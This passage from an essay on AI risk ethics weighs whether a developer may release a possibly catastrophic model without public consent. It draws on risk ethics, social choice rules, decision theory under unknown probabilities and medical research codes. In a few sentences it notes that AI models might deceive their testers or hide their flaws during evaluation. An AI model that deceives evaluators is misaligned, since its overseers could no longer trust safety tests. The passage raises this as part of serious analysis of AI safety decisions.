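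His second rule requires the benefit to go to the person exposed. That permits the first version of the release and forbids the second. It also forbids most driving, since a stranger's trip across town doesn't benefit you. Hansson therefore lets people trade risks. You put up with the risk from other people's cars, and they put up with the risk from yours. You may live near a factory whose products you never use, while somebody else lives near the factory that makes what you buy.

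If trading risks were enough to justify them, a society could leave all the dangerous work to one class, even if that class were only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule therefore allows others to expose a person to a risk only if society shares out risks and benefits fairly and she gains from the arrangement.

This rule forbids the second version of the release unless the other six billion people get something comparable in return. The first version probably passes, though if the company's owners become very rich from a risk that everyone bears equally, everyone else may not be getting a fair share. But the rule doesn't require the company to ask anyone. Hansson wants a justification for exposing each person, and that justification could be sound even if the person had never heard of the release.

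He also objects to relying on expected value for catastrophes. Minimising the expected number of deaths makes sense for seat belts, because there are so many road accidents that chance evens out. Chance does not even out with a nuclear war, even if people make every other decision by the same method. In the invented case, the expected toll is eight million deaths, but the only possible results are that the model kills nobody or that it kills everybody.

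### Objections before and after the outcome

The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen summarises T. M. Scanlon's contractualism as the view that an action is right if one can justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so many people's small gains can't simply be added up to outweigh one person's large loss.

A contractualist assessing a risk must decide whether to consider people's objections before the outcome (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante approach. On this approach, nobody has much of an objection to the first version of the release, because everyone expects to gain about 350 days. In the second version, each poorer person expects to lose 15 days, but blocking the release would deprive each richer person of almost a year. If only the size of each person's stake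 matters, the richer person has the stronger objection and the release goes ahead. A contractualist who dislikes that result has to count unfairness as a separate ground for objecting.

On the *ex post* approach, whether a release is wrong depends a lot on how the deaths are distributed. Suppose that, instead of risking one catastrophe, the model produced a medicine that would kill one person in 1,000 at random. About eight million people would almost certainly die, each losing decades so that others could gain a year. Their objections would be overwhelming, so the release would be wrong.

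In the original case, there will most likely be no victims. If a contractualist discounts the possible victims' objections by the 0.1% chance that there will be any, the loss is again 15 days and the release looks acceptable. But the *ex post* approach then treats a 0.1% chance of killing everyone more leniently than the certain death of one person in 1,000, although the expected number of deaths is the same. If the contractualist doesn't discount the objections, even a tiny chance of death becomes very hard to justify.

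James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the general dilemma. If contractualism considers objections after the outcome, most public policy is hard to justify, but if it considers only expected outcomes, it is hard to tell apart from cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. All of these versions test whether the people at risk could reasonably object, and a company could apply that test without consulting them.

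### Being at a company's mercy

Republicanism, the political philosophy associated with Philip Pettit, gives a reason to object to imposing even a beneficial risk without permission. Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them. On his view, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree. Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm applied this idea to risk in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022).

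On this view, both versions of the release are wrong if the company decides alone, however good the odds. Something would be wrong even if it decided against the release, because everyone's survival would still have depended on its goodwill. But republicans needn't give every person a veto. Motorists also have power over pedestrians, and traffic laws, police and courts limit that power. A body that could stop the release and answered to the people at risk might limit the company's power in the same way.

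Liberal accounts of political legitimacy also suggest that a beneficial risk needs permission. Wong writes in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that modern liberal theorists generally consider an institution's decisions legitimate only if it can justify them to the people they affect. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, resembles risky AI deployment in that it affects everyone and may leave nobody able to opt out. Wong discusses a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer that decisions about geoengineering are legitimate if they come from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. A private company doesn't meet that standard. A licence from the US Congress would come closer, but Congress represents only about 4% of the people at risk.

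| Argument | Everyone gains a year, nobody asked | Only the richest quarter gains, nobody asked |
|---|---|---|
| Right against risk (McCarthy) | Probably permits | May permit |
| Fair system of risks (Hansson) | Permits, if the profits are fair too | Forbids |
| Contractualism, before the outcome | Permits | Permits, unless unfairness counts separately |
| Contractualism, after the outcome | Permits only if objections are discounted by probability | The same |
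| Republicanism | Forbids | Forbids |
| Liberal legitimacy | Forbids | Forbids |

Theories about risk itself mostly allow the first version of the release without anyone's permission, whereas the theories that firmly require permission are about power. Someone who thinks developers must ask first therefore has a stronger argument if they object to who makes the decision than if they claim a right never to be put at risk. The invented case favors the company, however, because it guarantees every person an equal share of the benefits.

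### Eight billion patients

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery is a useful reminder that refusing an operation can also be fatal. It is much less useful as a defence of a developer's decision, because a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks her own life, and others with the same disease can refuse. A developer cannot release a superintelligence only to the people who accept the risk.

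People's interests differ as well. Suppose the risk in the first version of the invented case were 2% instead of 0.1%. Someone with 10 years left would lose 0.2 years on average and gain 0.98, so they would benefit overall. Someone with 60 years left would lose 1.2 years on average for the same gain, so they would be worse off. A surgeon who could only operate on a woman and her granddaughter together would not go ahead just because the average result for the two of them was favourable.

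The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes Plato's argument against democracy, that the sick must go to a physician and those who need governing must go to someone able to govern. Medicine has since moved away from this view. According to the same entry, a single patient with no medical training can now veto some treatments against the advice of many experts. A developer who relies on the comparison between deploying risky AI and surgery therefore accepts a stricter consent rule than it could satisfy.

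A defender could treat humanity as one patient with a fatal disease and count the average benefit as the patient's benefit. Unlike a patient, though, humanity can't answer a request for permission without some agreed way to speak for it, and choosing that way is the problem the comparison was supposed to avoid.

### The veto problem

Hansson explains why requiring everyone's agreement, the obvious way to respect everyone's choice, fails even for ordinary risks. You could stop him from driving in your town, he could stop you from heating your house with coal, and the result would be "a society of stalemates".

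The numbers are hopeless for a global decision. If each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance of unanimous agreement would be

(1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−8</sup> ≈ 0.03%.

Anything less than unanimity means exposing people who have said no, so it isn't informed consent.

Wong adds that the people affected by geoengineering include future generations, who can't agree to it. Wong also argues that people alive today can't be well informed if scientists themselves are deeply uncertain, and that their agreement is hardly voluntary if refusing makes no difference. The Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines for geoengineering, ask researchers to notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" to obtain their prior informed consent, which stops short of requiring it.

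Wong thinks critics of geoengineering are too quick to call it illegitimate because people can't decide on it directly. That conclusion follows if you favour participatory democracy, in which the people subject to a decision should take part in making it. Someone who prefers representative democracy may be satisfied if elected representatives decide. Wong is surely right that the kind of consent people demand depends on the political system they favour, but a developer that has asked neither the public nor its representatives doesn't meet either standard.

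Häggström made a similar retreat in his 2025 paper, settling for democratic instead of individual consent. He argued that democratic consent would be necessary even without a risk of extinction, since success would also disrupt every part of the labour market. In his 2026 essay, he called a blanket requirement of unanimity "a bit much", even for him, and asked for at least "a solid majority of the world's population".

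Approval by one country's voters, approval by a majority of the world and consent from everyone at risk are different standards. Voters in one country could authorise its companies through an election while most of the world objected. A worldwide majority vote would meet that objection, but no existing institution could organise one. Even if 60% voted in favour, 3.2 billion people would face a risk they had rejected, and it would be more accurate to say that the majority had overruled them than that humanity had consented. A majority vote may still be the best option available, because everyone would have an equal say and no arrangement lets people opt out individually. But justifying the risk this way requires a defence of majority rule, rather than an appeal to consent.

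### Permission without asking

A developer might say that people would agree if they thought about it properly. Appeals to hypothetical consent are respectable, and John Rawls used one to derive principles of justice. But Hansson objects that people in an imagined fair situation could still use different rules for dealing with risk. In the first version of the invented case, people who maximise their expected years of life would accept the release. People who want the worst possible outcome to be as good as possible would refuse it, because the worst outcome is that everyone dies this week. Whether people would agree therefore depends on which rule we assume they use, so their imagined agreement adds no further justification for the release.

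Wong raises the related objection that hypothetical consent isn't consent. A developer with good reasons could present them directly, without inventing people who accept them. Imagining what someone would say makes most sense when that person can't answer, as with an unconscious patient in an emergency, but most of the world's adults can answer.

Another reply is that people have already consented by using AI. Wong calls this implied consent, which means inferring people's agreement from what they do in similar situations, such as the risks they accept in the market. He objects that this assumes an objective way to tell whether two technologies are equally risky. It also assumes that people have unchanging values, which they apply both when they shop and when they make decisions for society. Whoever claims to know the right measure of risk can then decide for everyone else.

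With AI there is a simpler problem, which is that someone who stops using a chatbot is in as much danger from a rogue superintelligence as before. Using the product is therefore little evidence of whether a person accepts the risk. In an example from Locke that Simons mentions in his review, a man wakes up in a room and stays because he is enjoying the conversation, unaware that the door is locked. He stays voluntarily even though he couldn't leave. Many satisfied users of AI may be in a similar position. People who have never used it can't escape the risk either, and they don't get the enjoyment of using it.

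A developer could also point out that its releases are legal. Elected governments could ban them and have not, which may look like permission to someone who favours representative democracy. This argument is better than the previous two because the institutions exist and people can vote to change them. But Wong notes that legitimate institutions can still make illegitimate decisions, and failing to pass a law may not count as a decision at all. A legislature that let companies sell software before anyone took the risk of extinction seriously has not given permission for that risk, roughly as Mohr's consent to surgery on her right ear did not cover surgery on her left. It also cannot give permission on behalf of people in other countries.

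### The risk of not releasing

A more troubling reply is that blocking the release also puts people at risk without their consent. Some people who die during the delay would have lived longer if the company had gone ahead. If a dying woman wants the new treatments and a regulator forbids the release, Oberdiek's argument about autonomy seems to support her, because the regulator has taken away one of her options.

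One answer is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. McCarthy's right is a right against others imposing risks of harm, and a company that withholds a model doesn't cause anyone's cancer. Hansson likewise says it matters morally whether people take a risk themselves or have others impose it on them. Someone who cares only about outcomes will reject the distinction between killing and failing to save, and even someone who accepts it may doubt that it covers a regulator who actively stops a willing seller from helping a willing patient.

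The reply succeeds against the unanimity rule. If every option needs everyone's agreement, then not releasing the model needs it too, and neither option will get it. Some people will face the consequences, possibly including death, of a choice they rejected, so there has to be a procedure for deciding whose view prevails. This supports having a fair procedure, but it doesn't show that the developer should decide.

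In the first version of the invented case, if the company waits a month to consult people, about five million people will die without getting their extra year, a loss of about five million years of life. The expected loss from the release is 320 million years. A month's delay would therefore save more years of life than it lost if the consultation led the company to reduce the risk by as little as 2%, from 0.1% to 0.098%. A year's delay would need a reduction of about a fifth. So even on net benefit alone, the company should be willing to wait quite a while if the people it asks might point out something useful.

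### A formal model of collective consent

If neither unanimity nor a bare majority is satisfactory, a rule somewhere in between may be. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for one using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions. In their model, each voter reports how good each option is and which options are acceptable. The method then lists the options that society consents to, which may be all of them or none. Choosing among the listed options is a separate step.

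The paper gives three reasons to leave an option off the list: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists. A simple approval threshold, such as 50%, addresses the first but doesn't protect minorities, because 51% of voters can approve something disastrous for the other 49%.

To protect minorities, the researchers adapt the economist Hervé Moulin's idea that a group should be able to veto a share of the options proportional to its size. Under their basic rule, 35 voters out of 100 who agree with one another can block their three least favourite options out of ten, provided they find all three unacceptable. This rule has the opposite weakness, since it can let through options that almost nobody likes if the people who dislike them don't agree on what would be better.

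Their preferred rule, the approval-weighted veto core, combines the two protections. A group *S* can block an option *c* if every member finds it unacceptable and

|*S*| / *s<sub>c</sub>* > 1 − *b*,

where |*S*| is the size of the group, *s<sub>c</sub>* is the number of voters who accept *c*, and *b* is the fraction of all options that everyone in the group prefers to *c*. Every option on the final list then has the approval of at least half the voters. In the worst case for a group of *s* voters out of *n*, where everybody else accepts the options it dislikes, it can still veto a fraction *s*/(*n* − *s*) of them. For small groups this is close to their share of the population, and it rises to 1 as a group approaches half.

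In a choice between releasing a model and not releasing it, opponents of the release prefer one option out of two, so *b* in the formula is 1/2. They can therefore block the release if they are more than half as numerous as its supporters. This means the release needs the approval of about two-thirds of voters, which is one way to make Häggström's "solid majority" precise.

But the rule applies equally to *not* releasing the model. If 60% of people accept only release and 40% accept only withholding the model, society consents to neither, even though one of them will happen. The framework is more useful when compromises are available, such as a delayed or limited release. By the third principle, an option that everybody accepts eliminates every option that somebody rejects. A slower release that everyone accepted would therefore beat a faster one that some people rejected, even if the faster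 one had larger total benefits. With eight billion voters, however, an option that everyone accepts is unlikely to exist.

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets on subjects including elections, kidney allocation and self-driving cars. In one dataset, people had ranked four AI-written answers to each of 319 ethical questions and could mark answers as unacceptable. Majority approval let through an answer that a minority should have been able to block in 50 cases. The basic minority rule never did that, but in 52 cases it let through an answer that fewer than half the people accepted. The approval-weighted rule made neither mistake, but it often admitted answers that someone had rejected when there was another that everyone accepted. The researchers therefore add a step that compares options in pairs and removes the inferior ones. These results show that the choice of rule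 matters in practice, although judging a chatbot's answers is very different from deciding whether to risk everyone's life.

The model assumes that voters answer honestly and that somebody has already decided who gets to vote. Its result also depends on the list of options, so someone other than the company would have to write the ballot. Suppose the company replaces its single release with nine nearly identical versions that opponents think are equally bad. Not releasing is then one option out of ten, so *b* falls to 1/10 and the opponents need just over 47% of the vote to block the release, instead of just over a third.

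## How each approach fares when the probabilities are unknown

The release in the previous section had a stated risk of 1 in 1,000, but real developers have no such number. Suppose instead that expert estimates of the chance that the model kills everyone range from 0.1% to 20%, and nobody can narrow that range. If the model doesn't kill everyone, it still adds a year to each person's life.

### A range with both answers in it

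Let *p* be the probability of disaster. Each person gains one year with probability 1 − *p* and loses an average of 40 years with probability *p*, so the expected gain in years is

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 40 = 1 − 41*p*.

The release's net effect on the average life is positive if the probability *p* is below 1/41, or about 2.4%. At 0.1%, the release adds almost a year to the average life, and at 20% it shortens it by more than seven years.

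Averaging the two estimates doesn't settle whether the release is a good idea, because two respectable ways of combining forecasts give opposite answers. The ordinary average is about 10%, which is too high to justify the release, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.4%, which is low enough.

Some decision theorists represent this sort of ignorance with imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a single one. On a strict version of this approach, one option beats another only if it does better for every probability in the set. Here neither option does, so the calculation neither supports the release nor rules it out. A looser version, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the best and worst results. Under that rule, the release is a mistake if the worst result gets more than about 12% of the weight,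 but no evidence about AI can determine what weight to use.

The unknown probability affects the decision only if the break-even point is inside the range of possible values. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching beats never launching at any risk below 97%, so the answer is the same at 0.1% and 20%. In the invented case, ten extra years of life instead of one would move the break-even point to 20%. A developer that can't show the risk is low therefore has a reason to argue that the benefits are enormous, although they are about as hard to estimate as the risk.

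### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Very unlikely outcomes can also make a net-benefit calculation go wrong. With 10<sup>16</sup> potential future people, changing the probability of extinction by one in a billion changes the expected number of future lives by ten million. A release might raise the probability by that much, or lower it by helping to prevent a pandemic. Nobody could detect such a small difference, but it could outweigh every benefit the developer can measure.

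You could refuse to let such tiny probabilities decide anything, but then you would have to turn down at least one trade that looks worthwhile. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, illustrates this with a story in which God offers a dying person a ticket for more life. Suppose your ticket is certain to give you one year, and you can repeatedly swap it for one with ten times as many years and a 0.1% smaller chance of working. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 10,000 of them you have given up a certain year for a 1 in 22,000 chance of an absurdly long life.

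Beckstead and Thomas consider all three possible responses unpalatable. Under a reckless theory, you accept every swap. Under a timid theory, you refuse a swap at some point, and so pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The third response is to say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last isn't better than the first. Francis's *Summary* gives everyday examples of recklessness and timidity: borrowing from a loan shark to pay for a party because your lottery ticket might win, and running out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops.

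The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes from the paradox that formal decision theory fails when values are huge. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he says people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational, as they did for most of history. This seems sensible on a deathbed, but if the theory fails at high stakes, a developer whose defence is an expected-value calculation can't use that calculation to show that a risk of extinction is worth taking.

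In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) says he thinks the problem is a distraction. He accepts that a principle of avoiding any conceivable disaster would prohibit almost everything, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are "very far from tiny". His reply holds for Christiano's 10%, but less clearly for one company's decision to release one model, where the added risk could be one in a million or one in a billion.

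### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman identifies a related problem that doesn't need an absurdly large prize. He considers a society that must estimate how variable its future consumption is from limited data. If it knew the variability, it could use a bell curve, on which extreme disasters are so rare that it could safely ignore them. Having to estimate the variability makes the curve's tail fatter, so the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size.

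Weitzman measures the size of a disaster by the fall in the logarithm of consumption. On that scale, the value of a little extra consumption rises exponentially with the size of the disaster, because people who have almost nothing would value it so much. The probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size, which is eventually too slow to offset the exponential rise. The expected value of having a little more in the future is therefore infinite, a result known as the "dismal theorem", and the society should apparently give up nearly everything today to get it.

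Putting a limit on how bad things can get removes the infinity, but then the answer depends on the limit. Weitzman sets it with a parameter λ, which is the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. In his numerical example, the share of consumption worth giving up to eliminate a catastrophe of probability *q* works out as

λ*q* / (1 + λ*q*).

Studies of how people value their own lives suggest a λ of about 100. Nobody knows how to measure λ for a civilisation, but Weitzman thinks it is presumably much higher, and tries 1,000. To avoid a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the society should give up a third of its consumption if λ is 100, and 83% if it is 1,000.

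In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. He later concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that no universal rule determines when to use cost-benefit analysis. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern are more critical of relying on it for climate change. They told The Intercept that "we cannot pretend (i.e., act as if) we know the probabilities" of extreme events.

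Weitzman wanted to keep cost-benefit analysis but ask, case by case, how much evidence there is that the damage would be limited. Genetically modified crops worried him less than climate change because natural selection has already tried countless mutations, and asteroids worried him less because astronomers have data on orbits and past collisions. He also listed "runaway computer systems" as a possible catastrophe and ranked them below climate change. By his test, AI should probably rank higher now, since there is no record of superintelligent systems to learn from and no known principle that would limit the harm.

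### When the estimate is reassuring

A developer could reply that it has studied its model carefully and found a risk far below 0.1%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very low estimates deserve special suspicion. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the event that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

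A safety report provides only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe through a flawed argument is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the reported figure.

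The chance that an argument contains a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers got the scrutiny that top journals give. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Longer arguments also have more places to go wrong. One with 30 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, has a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>, which is far smaller than the chance that somebody made a mistake in deriving such a number.

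Suppose an AI developer estimates a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, but there is a 1% chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed, and a 5% chance of disaster if it is. The risk is then about 1 in 2,000, and the expected death toll is four million instead of 8,000.

Price recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Someone who gave the managers' number a 99% chance of being right and the engineers' number a 1% chance should have estimated the risk at about 11 times the managers' figure. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster.

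In general, a flawed argument can overestimate a risk as easily as underestimate it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to be too high. By the same logic, people who are 99.9% sure that superintelligence will kill everyone should lower their estimates. Correcting for possible flaws in the argument hardly changes middling estimates. In an example from Ord and colleagues, it moves a 10% risk to 10.001%.

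Another objection is that nobody can prove even that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that when there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous, so the two worries cancel out. A frontier developer can't give that reply if it has described how its own models could cause a catastrophe.

A second, independent safety argument greatly reduces the risk. If it also has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the risk in the AI example falls from 1 in 2,000 to about 6 in a million. But independence is hard to get. Häggström points out that developers' tests are informative only if the model isn't deceiving the testers. Two safety arguments that both depend on the model behaving honestly during tests would both fail if it deceived the testers.

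### What 2% meant, and what it adds up to

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson defined the "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own "might be as high as 0.02". Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger, and he corrected that misreading in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He then gave a separate estimate, also about 2%, of the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

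Häggström treated the parameter as a limit on the risk from AI development, and warned against applying it to one release at a time. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of disaster, a disaster would be more likely than not by the 35th release, and its probability would reach 87% by the 100th. Keeping the total risk at 2% over 35 releases would require limiting the risk of each to about 1 in 1,700. A single release is also unlikely to answer all of humanity's greatest questions.

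The releases may not be independent, though. Suppose there is a 2% chance that every model built with current methods is lethal, and otherwise none is. Then the risk over 35 releases is still 2%, because either the first release is lethal or none of them is. The truth is presumably somewhere between these cases, and the risk may also rise as models become more capable.

A good track record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A developer whose releases each carried an independent 2% risk would still have a two-in-three chance of getting through the first 20 safely. Ruling out a 2% risk with 95% confidence would take 149 safe releases, even assuming that later models are no more dangerous than earlier ones. Price suggests the rate of serious airline accidents, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk from a technology that could kill everyone. Confirming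 that limit by experience would take about 30 million safe releases. A developer could therefore show that it meets the limit only by argument, and arguments are rarely that reliable.

### Asking people to accept unknown odds

Procedural legitimacy has an advantage when the probabilities are unknown, since a legislature can decide without knowing them, as it does when it votes on a war. But the procedures also work less well under those conditions.

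Informed consent is the clearest case, because a developer can't tell people the size of a risk it doesn't know. It could instead disclose the disagreement, by telling people that estimates run from 0.1% to 20% and that nobody knows which is right. People can knowingly accept that gamble, but it differs from one with a known 2% risk, and many people like it less. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. If a developer obtained permission by quoting a single confident number, that permission wouldn't cover the uncertainty the developer left out.

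Voters can authorise a disaster, but Condorcet's jury theorem gives some reason to hope that the majority will tend to be right. If 101 voters each have a 55% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is almost always right. However, if each has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 1,001 is almost always wrong. When experts disagree on a question, it is hard to know whether each voter is more likely to be right or wrong. Voters who all get their information from the same few experts also make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent.

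Expert reviewers may miss the same flaws as the developer's staff if they trained in the same field and use the same tests. Ord and colleagues recommend a "red team" whose job is to argue that the danger is real. They also want independent groups to repeat the calculations and look for other ways to reach the same estimate.

Deliberation takes time, and people die while they wait for the benefits. When the probability of catastrophe is unknown, it is hard to decide even how long to deliberate, because the answer depends on roughly how large the risk is. In the invented case, a year's delay had to cut a 0.1% risk by about a fifth to be worthwhile, but if the risk is 20%, cutting it to 19.98% is enough. With Bostrom's 1,400-year lives, a year's delay loses more than 80 billion years of life. That is several times the entire expected loss from launching at a 0.1% risk, so no safety improvement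 could justify the delay at that level of risk.

### One optimist is enough

A stronger case for shared decisions comes from what happens when several people can each act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, begin with *N* people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some action, and each will do so if they think its value is positive. Their estimates equal the true value *V* plus an independent random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead with a harmful action is

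1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One person acting alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them makes it is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. If the five decide by majority vote instead, they make it only 3% of the time.

In this model, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though nobody is selfish or biased. In 1859, Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Similarly, the AI company with the lowest estimate of the risk will tend to release first. Companies also profit from their releases, which should make the problem worse than in the model.

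When anyone can block an action, the curse works in reverse and good actions are blocked too often. If the true value is +1 and each of the five has a veto, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them blocks the action. The argument therefore counts as much against requiring unanimity as against acting alone.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that sensible people would allow for the unilateralist's curse. A person's decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others probably think acting is a bad idea. In the post's example of 15 people whose impressions are each 75% accurate, someone with a favourable impression should, in equilibrium, act only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful action then happens 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression and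 less than 2% if the group decides by majority vote. Even perfectly rational developers would therefore do much better to vote.

Some of the best-known acts of defiance turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Ellsberg, who also devised the urn experiment. He leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critic's post, argues that acting alone is usually beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent thought that a bias towards acting alone was useful. Neither explanation proves that defiance has usually been harmful. But a leaked document can't kill everyone, so the success of past leaks is a poor guide to whether to release a model that might.

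The argument from the unilateralist's curse is about making fewer mistakes, and it doesn't show who has a right to decide. In the model, letting the tallest person decide for everyone works almost as well as a vote. A vote among AI companies would also reduce the curse without giving anyone else a say. It would probably be biased, since it would leave out people who could have built such a company but thought it was too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues mention this bias and the moral case for including everyone affected, but leave open who should vote.

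### Choosing without a probability

**Maximin** is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It forbids the hypothetical release if only releasing the model could lead to everyone dying. If everyone could also die in a pandemic that the model would have helped to stop, maximin favours neither option. The rule also treats a one in a billion chance of extinction the same as a 20% chance.

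The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions he takes from Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, some options must have unacceptable outcomes, and people must care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees. He adds that the outcomes must be realistic threats. These limits make the rule much more sensible, but they don't settle the case of AI. A healthy 30-year-old may not care much about an extra year of life, while someone with cancer may want it more than almost anything else. Bostrom would also say that everyone now alive will still die of other causes under the safest option, so it guarantees them very little.

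The **precautionary principle** has many versions. A mild one, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. A strong one forbids any action that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids everything, including precautions, because every option carries risks. Aaronson's favourite example is the opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. The activists thought they were saving the world, but he believes they caused more fossil fuels to be burned.

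The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein by requiring consistency, meaning that the standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. If a conceivable route to catastrophe is enough to stop a release, then a conceivable route from delay to catastrophe is enough to stop the delay, so the standard is too low. The precautionary principle becomes usable when the standard is raised until it no longer rules out every option. The remaining question is whether an AI takeover meets the higher standard and whether the dangers of delay do.

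Price uses the slogan "big bang, low bar" to argue that people who dismiss an extinction risk need a much stronger case than people who raise it, because wrongly dismissing it would be so harmful. Emergency rooms similarly accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Häggström also wants developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. A low bar is easy to defend for investigating a risk, which has relatively few downsides, but banning something needs more argument because a ban has downsides of its own.

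Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed **robust decision-making**, a method for finding a plan with acceptable results across many possible futures instead of the best plan for one of them. Suppose the company could first run a harmless one-year trial that never gives a false alarm about a safe model. The table shows roughly how many years each option adds to the average life, compared with never releasing the model.

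| | Risk is 0.1% | Risk is 2% | Risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1.0 | 0.2 | −7.2 |
| Release after a trial that catches 90% of lethal models | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Release after a trial that catches 50% of lethal models | 1.0 | 0.6 | −3.1 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 90% trial is a good choice because it does at least about as well as releasing now or never releasing, whatever the risk. People who disagree about the probability of disaster can therefore still agree on the trial, provided they accept that it catches 90% of lethal models. If it catches only half, it is a bad choice at a 20% risk. So the method replaces a question about the probability of disaster with one about the quality of a test. This is progress because researchers can study tests, for instance by planting flaws in models and counting how many the testers find. They still can't be sure that a more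 capable model wouldn't hide its flaws better.

A related rule is to **prefer steps that people can reverse**. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. Even then, withdrawing a model gets harder as people come to depend on it. Less than three months after ChatGPT's launch, Aaronson asked by what right anyone could take generative AI away.

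Weitzman warns that losses can be irreversible on both sides. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but money spent on unnecessary clean energy can't be recovered either. With AI, delay is irreversible for the people who die during it. Society, though, can normally still release the model after a delay, whereas extinction leaves no options. This favours waiting, provided that the wait is temporary. Bostrom's fear that a short pause could become a permanent ban is a serious objection. A fixed end date would partly answer it, but somebody would need the authority to set the date and make every developer keep to it.

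## What medical research requires before people are exposed to risk

Medical researchers often have to expose people to a risk, partly for the benefit of others, before anyone knows how large the risk is. Their rules require both permission and a good balance of benefits against risks.

The first international code came out of the trial of German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) begins: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." Volunteers must be free to refuse, and they must know the purpose of the experiment and its foreseeable hazards. The other nine points mostly restrict what researchers may do even to a willing volunteer. The risk may never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and the scientist in charge must be prepared to stop at any stage. Nobody may run an experiment that they have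 reason to believe will kill or disable someone, except "perhaps" when the doctors running it are also subjects. (AI developers would arguably qualify for that exception, since a catastrophe would kill them too, but their own willingness doesn't make anyone else a volunteer.)

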